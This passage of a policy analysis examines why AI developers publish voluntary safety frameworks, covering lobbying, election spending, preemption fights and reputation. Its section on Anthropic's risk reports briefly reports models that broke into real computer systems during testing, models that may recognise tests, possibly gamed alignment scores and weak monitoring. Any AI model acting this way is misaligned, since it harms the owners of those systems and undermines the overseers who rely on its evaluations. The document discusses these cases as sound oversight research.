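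That stronger claim fits Anthropic but not OpenAI. Anthropic removed its most demanding promise as the thresholds approached, as the explanation predicts. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework but applied the old thresholds to Astra first, accepting delays, using additional computing and restricting sales to do so. The delays lasted weeks, however, and nobody knows whether either company would accept a year-long delay.

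Cost is a poor explanation for how developers treat individual injuries. Delaying a leading model by a month almost certainly costs OpenAI more than compensating one bereaved family would, yet it accepted the delay and contested the family's claim. The explanation works only if the cost of compensation includes the later claims that a single defeat might encourage, which could be very expensive.

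The more important difference may be who controls the cost. OpenAI decided when Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and Anthropic decided which of its promises to keep. A defendant that loses in court cannot choose what it pays. This may be why both companies have spent substantial sums on commitments they can revise while resisting smaller payments that someone else would set.

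## Forestalling binding regulation as an explanation

Developers that prefer obligations they can revise have a reason to stop legislators from writing binding ones. They can lobby against a bill, or adopt a modest rule of their own so that fewer people think a bill is necessary. Under this explanation, developers published the frameworks because they expected regulation of powerful models and hoped to avoid or soften it.

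This would also explain part of the contrast with present harms. A voluntary rule can forestall a law only where no law yet applies. Copyright and product liability law already bound developers in 2023, and no promise to authors or users would have removed either, so developers had to argue in court that the law was on their side. Hardly any law dealt with catastrophic risk from AI, so voluntary frameworks could still forestall legislation.

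### How a voluntary rule can deter a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled the mechanism by treating politics like a market that a newcomer might enter. People who want a law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby, which takes time and money. If companies have already fixed part of the problem, a law would add less, and campaigning for it may no longer be worth the effort.

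In a simplified version, the public campaigns only if:

B(L) − B(v) > F

L is the level of safety a law would require, v is the level companies provide voluntarily, B is what each level is worth to the public, and F is the cost of the campaign for the law. Companies look for the lowest v at which the campaign is not worth its cost, as long as providing v costs them less than obeying the law.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of safety is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $5 million. A law would require ten units, and a campaign to pass it would cost the public $40 million. If companies do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile because the law would bring $100 million in benefits, and the companies would spend $50 million on compliance. If they volunteer six units, the law would add only $40 million in benefits, so the public would gain nothing after paying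 for the campaign, and the companies would spend $30 million instead of $50 million.

The public loses nothing in this example. It gets $60 million of safety without campaigning, the same amount it would have had left after paying for a campaign. Forestalling a law is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful if the public overestimates what the companies are doing, or if the companies cut back once campaigners have stopped pushing for a law.

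Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemical releases. Companies reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, and the economists took that growth as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. The measure is imperfect because members may also put pressure on companies directly.

The timing in AI fits the model reasonably well. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act throughout 2023. That May, US senators questioned Sam Altman about regulation, and in July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Anthropic published the first framework two months later. But Altman suggested to the senators that the government license powerful models, which would be unexpected if he were trying to avoid binding rules. He may have meant it, or he may have thought that licensing was unlikely or that OpenAI could help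 design it.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The best-studied precedent is Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it required every member to join the programme.

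Responsible Care was built much like a catastrophic-risk framework. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but no results that a company had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each one decided by how much. They also graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

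King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members were dirtier than comparable companies outside the programme, and they did not improve faster. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that difference lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

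The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions as a whole did fall by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 it was the companies outside Responsible Care whose progress sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the non-members.

This study shows how a voluntary programme can attract companies that need protection from criticism more than they want to change. It measured pollution, so it cannot show whether Responsible Care prevented any law. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a nuclear power industry body that seems to have made reactors safer and was backed by a regulator. That body twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. This comparison suggests that AI frameworks should work better now than they did in 2023, when nobody could seek fines for breaking them.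 State attorneys general can now do so for some frameworks.

### Whether voluntary rules change minds

The strategy succeeds only if people who would have demanded a law stop demanding it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants first said whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about voluntary steps that companies might take instead, and answered again. The versions they read varied in whether all companies or only half took part, and in whether the standard was demanding (70 percent recycled content) or weak (30 percent).

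Voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, mostly when the whole industry joined. In simulations based on the results, described in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation won 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing, 16 percent when every company adopted a weak standard, and 4 percent when every company adopted a demanding one. An industry can therefore get most of the political benefit from a weak standard, provided every company adopts it.

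The AI frameworks look similarly broad and shallow. The best-known American developers all promised one at Seoul, and Stelling and colleagues gave the texts poor scores. If the simulations applied to AI, support for strict laws should have collapsed after Seoul.

Later experiments give reason to doubt that the effect is so large. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies about real companies with more than 2,800 participants. Telling people about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on their support for a bottle-deposit law. People thought better of the company after learning of the pledges, but did not find its opinion of the law more persuasive.

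In the second study, participants' support for regulation rose by about three points out of 100 after they read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides. Kim and colleagues also tried to replicate Malhotra and colleagues' result and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points. As in the Walmart study, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for a law that would require them.

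Kim and colleagues attribute their small net effect to two opposing reactions. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which lowered their support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which raised their support.

None of these experiments involved AI, and few voters have heard of a responsible scaling policy. The readers of such policies are officials, legislative staff and campaigners. Kim and colleagues say their results reveal little about companies' credibility with those groups, but Malhotra and colleagues did find an effect among them. If frameworks have discouraged any legislation, they have probably done so by influencing a small number of specialists.

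### What OpenAI offered Washington

OpenAI came close to proposing an explicit exchange of voluntary safety work for relief from state law. The submission Lehane sent to the White House science office in March 2025, which also argued for fair use, began with a section on federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. He proposed a partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department on "a purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body.

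Companies would share what they knew about risks and have their models tested at secure federal sites. The government would help develop standards for evaluating models and would give companies classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies that took part would also find it easier to win government contracts.

In return, Lehane asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. Participating companies would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". He cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of such regulation. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

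Lehane's two main reasons were that many different state laws would slow American companies down, and that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The second reason would count against almost any domestic regulation, so it is weak on its own. The first is stronger for rules on how a developer trains a model, because a company can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas.

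This proposal is good evidence that OpenAI thought it could trade voluntary testing for protection from binding law. Both sides of the trade concerned the same kind of harm, since the tests would have covered weapons and cyberattack and the preempted laws would have dealt with frontier security. The word "including" leaves it unclear whether the liability protections would also have covered, say, a claim by an injured user.

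It is weaker evidence about why OpenAI had written its Preparedness Framework fifteen months earlier. Lehane did not mention the framework in his section on preemption, and OpenAI may have adopted it for one reason and later found another use for it. But OpenAI returned to the idea in its letter to Newsom that August and in the Illinois bill it backed in 2026.

### The moratorium and the executive order

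The House of Representatives soon passed a much broader measure than Lehane had proposed. Its budget bill of 22 May 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically regulating AI. The moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, so it would have blocked Colorado's law on discrimination along with any state law on catastrophic risk. Developers would not have had to test or publish anything in return.

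The developers disagreed about the moratorium. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it, and Lehane expressed sympathy for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in The New York Times that it was too blunt, given how quickly AI was changing, and asked Congress for a federal transparency standard instead. Senators offered to shorten the ban and add exceptions, but the compromise failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

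Supporters failed again that autumn when they tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

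An executive order cannot override a state law, so Trump also asked officials to draft a bill that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety alone. The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, and four months later the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against that law. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House again called for overriding state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

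Another executive order in 2026 resembles the voluntary half of Lehane's proposal. It asked, but did not require, developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, said this left AI development in a "Wild West environment", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

By October 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, about half of them meant to reduce harm, according to a count quoted in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. But Congress had not overridden the states' frontier AI laws.

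The campaign for preemption shows that several developers wanted to prevent binding state rules. But it only loosely fits the theory of strategic self-regulation, in which companies make a law unnecessary by doing part of what it would require. The House moratorium would have removed state laws whether or not a company had a framework, and the developers lobbying for it relied on political allies. The moratorium also treated distant and present harms alike, so it gives little support to the idea that developers accept regulation of distant harms to escape regulation of present ones.

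### What lobbying records show

A company that spends more than a modest amount on in-house lobbying of the federal government must file a disclosure form every quarter. The form lists the company's total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, its lobbyists, the general issues and specific bills they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted.

A company does not have to disclose in its federal lobbying reports whether it supported or opposed a bill, how much it spent on each issue, or which officials its lobbyists met. The reports also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, where most of the fights over AI laws have taken place, as well as advertising and donations to election groups. Trade associations file separately, and their forms do not show which members asked for what.

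The table gives spending by the main developers. The 2025 totals for the four largest come from Bloomberg's count, relayed in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The 2026 figures for Meta, Amazon and Google are sums of two quarters, reported in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and in the later article that quotes Beyer. The other 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, relayed in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* on the Norwegian news site digi.no.

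| Developer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $8.8 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | Less than $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $2.2 million |

Lobbying spending by the large technology companies was roughly flat, while OpenAI nearly doubled its total from the first half of 2025 and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. Spending continued to rise in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier by POGO's calculation. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

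Analysts sometimes get different totals from these filings. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason is double counting, since outside lobbying firms report the fees they receive and the companies that hire them report the same money as an expense.

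Lobbying totals are a poor guide to how strongly a company opposes regulation. Anthropic, which has supported more binding safety laws than its rivals, increased its spending fastest. Axios links the increase partly to an unrelated dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Meta spends the most, but it lobbies on issues ranging from digital trade to radio spectrum.

The issues that companies name are somewhat more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan. Anthropic also listed export controls and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). A year earlier, Meta named intermediary liability and children's online safety, and Amazon named Section 230, the liability protection for online services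 (Axios, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out*, 2025).

The same companies lobby on catastrophic risk and on liability for present harms. But Meta and Amazon cared about intermediary liability long before they had chatbots, because they ran social networks and online shops. The lobbying form also does not include companies' positions, so a reader cannot tell from it whether Anthropic wanted stricter or looser safety standards. That information has to come from public letters and testimony.

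The AI lobby extends well beyond the developers. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen, described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Most represented corporate interests. Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*), several times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on all their lobbying.

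Still, six technology companies alone, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, had 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026). Issue One had counted 307 for the same companies in the first quarter.

### Election money on both sides

Companies and their executives have spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Much of the money goes to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that more than $180 million went to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that hide their donors before the 2026 midterm elections. It names OpenAI and Anthropic as donors, along with Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman,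 and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

Campaign Legal Center compares this to the cryptocurrency industry's heavy election spending to counter strict regulation. The comparison fits Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. It favours a single set of national rules over separate state laws. When Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the super PAC campaigned against him.

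The comparison does not fit Anthropic. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless there is a strong federal standard. The $180 million total therefore combines money from opposing sides of the same debate. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is an exaggeration, but opponents of state regulation do appear to have had much more money.

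Meta set up its own groups, and Issue One (2025) reports that it pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, including one for Californian elections. Neither Meta nor the founders of Leading the Future seem to have relied on frameworks to persuade voters that laws were unnecessary. If frameworks had been effective at this, the industry would have had less reason to spend so much on defeating legislators.

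Brockman donated as an individual, while OpenAI, the company he helps to run, was endorsing state safety laws. His donations are evidence of one senior executive's political aims, and perhaps of what OpenAI would prefer if it could choose, but they are not company policy.

### Academic accounts of industry influence

Some researchers think safety work can itself influence law. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, adapt a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003. A company can avoid a law by designing its technology to fall outside it, as file-sharing services tried to do with copyright, or it can try to change the law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that tests of AI models are now another way to change the law, because they support voluntary if-then commitments and make developers the authorities on what counts as safe.

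OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities were still "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. In 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of such testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". This kind of argument can delay regulation for a long time, because the companies run most of the tests and can always say that the science needs more work.

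The argument against writing specific tests into law may also be correct. A legislature that had done so in 2023 might now be requiring developers to run an obsolete test. Yew and Judge describe an effect on regulation that a company could produce without intending it. They do not claim that evaluations are useless or that developers are lying about their purpose. Their account of how frameworks could forestall law is plausible, but it does not establish that developers wrote them to do so.

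Yew and Judge also cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" for a similar reason. After a series of scandals in 2018, companies published principles and technical fixes for bias, such as ways to make facial recognition fairer, while critics wanted legal limits on its use.

Companies volunteered rules about bias when legislators were paying attention to biased algorithms, and rules about catastrophic risk when attention turned to that in 2023. If this explanation is right, developers make promises about whatever legislators are threatening to regulate, and have no special preference for distant harms. But the explanation fits Google and Microsoft much better than Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018 and whose founders had been writing about AI accidents since 2016.

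In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry steers regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said the industry exerts influence by setting the agenda, meaning it helps decide which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research.

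Influence over the agenda could explain why legislators might spend time on bioweapons instead of discrimination. But the interviews record what 17 experts believed, and they cannot show how often this happened. The legislative record does not suggest that attention to one harm reduced attention to the other. Colorado passed its discrimination law in the same year that California's legislature passed SB 1047, and California enacted laws on chatbots and on frontier AI within weeks of each other in 2025.

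Developers also face the opposite accusation, that they seek regulation to profit from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the number of state bills. Amodei replied with a blog post about the company's cooperation with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

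Anthropic could indeed gain if its rivals had to pay for precautions it already takes, though the state frontier laws do little to keep start-ups out. Sacks's accusation is also hard to reconcile with the theory that frameworks exist to prevent laws, because Anthropic wrote the first framework and then asked for legislation based on it.

### Laws that copied the frameworks

The main evidence against this explanation is that California, New York and Illinois all passed laws making frameworks compulsory for large developers. If developers meant their 2023 frameworks to prevent binding rules on catastrophic risk, the attempt failed within about two years.

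The frameworks probably even made these laws easier to pass. Legislators regulating an unfamiliar technology have to decide what to require and answer the objection that nobody can comply. By 2025 the companies had answered that objection themselves through their frameworks, and Anthropic cited existing practice in arguing for SB 53. Kim and colleagues had already suggested that voluntary efforts could show that regulation was feasible.

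In the model, a framework reduces both what a law would add and F, the cost of campaigning for that law. In the example above, six voluntary units were just enough to deter a campaign that cost $40 million. If campaigners can use the companies' own text as a ready-made bill, and this cuts the cost to $10 million, the campaign is worthwhile again, and the companies would have to volunteer nine units to deter it.

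A defender of the explanation could reply that developers may have hoped the frameworks would prevent binding laws, even though they failed to. The federal government also passed no binding law on catastrophic risk in these years, and the frameworks may have contributed to that. But Congress has passed few major technology laws for decades, so the frameworks explain little of its inaction.

A company can also use a framework to shape a law it expects to pass. The evidence for this is better. The state frontier laws mostly require each developer to follow a document it writes itself, and none sets its own limit on how dangerous a model may be. SB 1047 would have gone further, and legislators might have chosen something closer to it if they had no existing frameworks to copy.

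But shaping a law does not always weaken it. Illinois added independent audits, which most of the frameworks had not promised. The companies' aims also differed, since Anthropic wanted SB 53 to pass while OpenAI wanted federal and European commitments to count instead.

A single federal law could still serve both aims. It might require every large developer to publish a framework, much as California does, and in exchange override all state rules on AI. Developers would keep a duty they had largely written themselves and would no longer face state laws on discrimination or chatbots. Amodei and Lehane have both asked for federal standards, but that general support reveals much less than how they would respond to a bill that set a weak federal standard and removed stronger state protections for people already harmed.

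## Reputation and safety-washing as explanations

Even a framework that fails to prevent a law may help a developer sell its models, raise money and get a hearing from officials. If developers wrote frameworks mainly for their reputations, we would expect them to have kept the promises that outsiders could check, neglected the rest, and avoided fighting sympathetic claimants in public.

A company can gain a reputation for safety by taking precautions and publicizing them. This is ordinary good business, and the precautions work just as well if the motive was publicity. Safety-washing means presenting a company as safer than its conduct warrants, which can happen without lying because executives may believe their own publicity. To show that it happened, a critic needs a claim specific enough to be false and conduct that falls short of it. Showing deceit also requires evidence that the company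 knew the claim was false.

Whether outsiders can tell a careful company from a careless one depends on what they can check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety is worth $100 million in sales. Real safeguards would cost a careful developer $60 million and a careless one $150 million, because the careless one has to start from nothing. If customers can inspect the safeguards, only the careful developer will profit from earning the reputation. But if they can only read a policy, the careless developer can write a similar one for $1 million and gain the same sales.

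### Who might reward safety

Business customers want a model that will not leak their data or attack other people's computers, and they may take a framework as a sign that the developer is careful in general. Governments can offer contracts and a say in new rules. Investors want fewer scandals but dislike delays. Most people will never read a framework, but they may hear that one company is more responsible than another.

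It is uncertain how much any of these groups rewarded developers for safety. People liked Coca-Cola better after reading its pledges on plastic, and if AI companies are similar, the public probably gave them some credit too. OpenAI thought governments might give more, since it proposed in 2025 that companies volunteering for federal tests should find it easier to win contracts. That proposal doesn't show that governments gave any such reward, and in the clearest case of a government buyer responding to a developer's scruples, the buyer reacted unfavorably. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon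 case". The dispute concerned limits on use, not Anthropic's framework.

In a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, Dario Amodei cites that dispute as evidence that safety costs Anthropic money (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His list of costly acts also includes support for SB 53, strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. If Amodei is right, any gain in reputation has not yet fully made up for the money these decisions cost.

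Amodei also describes a strategy that depends partly on reputation. In his "race to the top", Anthropic shows that a leading company can build AI responsibly, which raises the standard for the whole industry. Rivals have more reason to follow if customers or officials notice the difference. An executive can therefore want a reputation for safety because he cares about safety, so evidence that a company sought one is little help in judging its sincerity.

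### The White House commitments

The best broad test of whether AI companies keep their promises concerns an earlier set of pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them had made in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

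| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |

The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13 percent, and xAI did not sign.

Companies did best where disclosure helped them. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. OpenAI, the highest scorer, lost points for not adequately reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. But some of those companies hardly develop models, and a company may reasonably keep its security measures secret.

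One would expect this pattern from companies that care about their reputations, but the study cannot identify safety-washing. Its scores depend on what companies publish, so a careless company with good publicists could outscore a careful one that publishes little. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also cannot show whether a company changed its behaviour because of the commitments or was already doing these things.

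The commitments also covered present harms. The companies promised to prioritise research on bias and discrimination, advance privacy and protect children, but the wording was so vague that Wang and colleagues question whether such promises mean much. Developers were evidently willing to make voluntary promises about present harms too, as long as they could not be sued over them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

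Anthropic's current framework commits it to publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, which allows a closer test. The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and deals partly with misalignment, the possibility that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, arguing that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment.

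In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

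A customer who read the public report could therefore reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. The public version also made Anthropic look somewhat better on monitoring than the internal version did, which is at least mild safety-washing. But Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It had also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. A company interested only in its image would have had little reason to do that.

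METR reached a similar verdict on the report's treatment of automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion in the equivalent section of the February report.

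METR is not a fully independent judge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a client. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. These are good reasons to discount METR's reassurance about the level of risk, but weaker reasons to discount its criticisms, which were presumably unwelcome at Anthropic.

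### What would prove an intent to deceive

Companies fall short of their promises for many reasons besides dishonesty. A promise may be too vague to judge whether it was kept, or staff may make mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Employees found a fourth case in those transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company trying to hide the fourth case would be unlikely to gather evidence of it for METR.

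Immature science adds to the difficulty. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. A developer can therefore unknowingly make a false reassuring claim, and a critic cannot easily disprove it.

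Evidence of deceit would have to show what people in the company knew when they made a claim. Examples would include an internal estimate that contradicted the public one, a draft from which someone had deleted bad news for no security or commercial reason, or a claim the company repeated after its own staff had shown it was wrong. Errors that nearly always favoured the company would be weaker evidence, because wishful thinking also produces them.

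Anthropic's statements about the pace of its research come closest to meeting this standard. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. However, Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it gave METR the private version, so this looks more like flattering wording than a lie.

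Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic controls most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could still state its main conclusions, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. The eight states now suing OpenAI over its safety claims may get further, since courts can order a defendant to produce internal documents.

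### Whether warnings advertise the product

Some critics think the warnings are publicity. A customer who hears that a company's model could help destroy civilisation may conclude that it is capable enough for routine work such as accounting. An essay in Undark argues that developers warn about their own technology partly because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat takes less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms.

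*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that warnings about existential risk caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting race made more people worry. This order makes it unlikely that warnings started the boom, though they could still have added to it.

A danger rating contains a claim about ability. When OpenAI said that Astra could break into a hardened browser, it was also telling security companies that Astra was very good at their work. That claim was specific enough to test, and it could be true even if it served as advertising. Advertising explains less well why OpenAI and Anthropic then kept their strongest hacking abilities from most customers, which created an air of exclusivity but also meant giving up sales. A developer that wanted only to impress customers could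 publish test scores without warning of catastrophe.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

The other common criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, developers could benefit from their warnings even if the warnings did nothing for their reputations.

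Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes in the first experiment, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter in the second, and all three measures in the third.

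Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The result most favourable to the critics came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and the larger third study found no such drop. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

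The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, but they measured opinions after a few headlines, not years of news coverage. A person can also rate every risk highly, but a legislative committee has to divide its time between issues such as bioweapons and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. State legislatures, at least, have passed laws on both kinds of harm.

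### What reputation predicts about the lawsuits

A company that cares about its image would take popular positions in its own name and leave unpopular ones to others. Several developers did roughly this in Colorado, where trade groups spoke at the hearings on algorithmic discrimination and no frontier developer did. OpenAI gave up the Illinois liability shield after a public backlash and endorsed a child-safety law that legislators were passing almost unanimously. The obvious exception is xAI, which sued Colorado openly.

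Reputation explains the court cases less well. Character Technologies and Google settled with bereaved families, which fits a concern for reputation. But OpenAI answered the Raines by arguing that their son had broken its terms of use, and few arguments could have hurt its image more. Defence lawyers often raise every available argument in their first answer because a court may not let them add one later, and OpenAI may have decided that a legal precedent would harm it more than bad publicity.

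## Pressure from employees and researchers as an explanation

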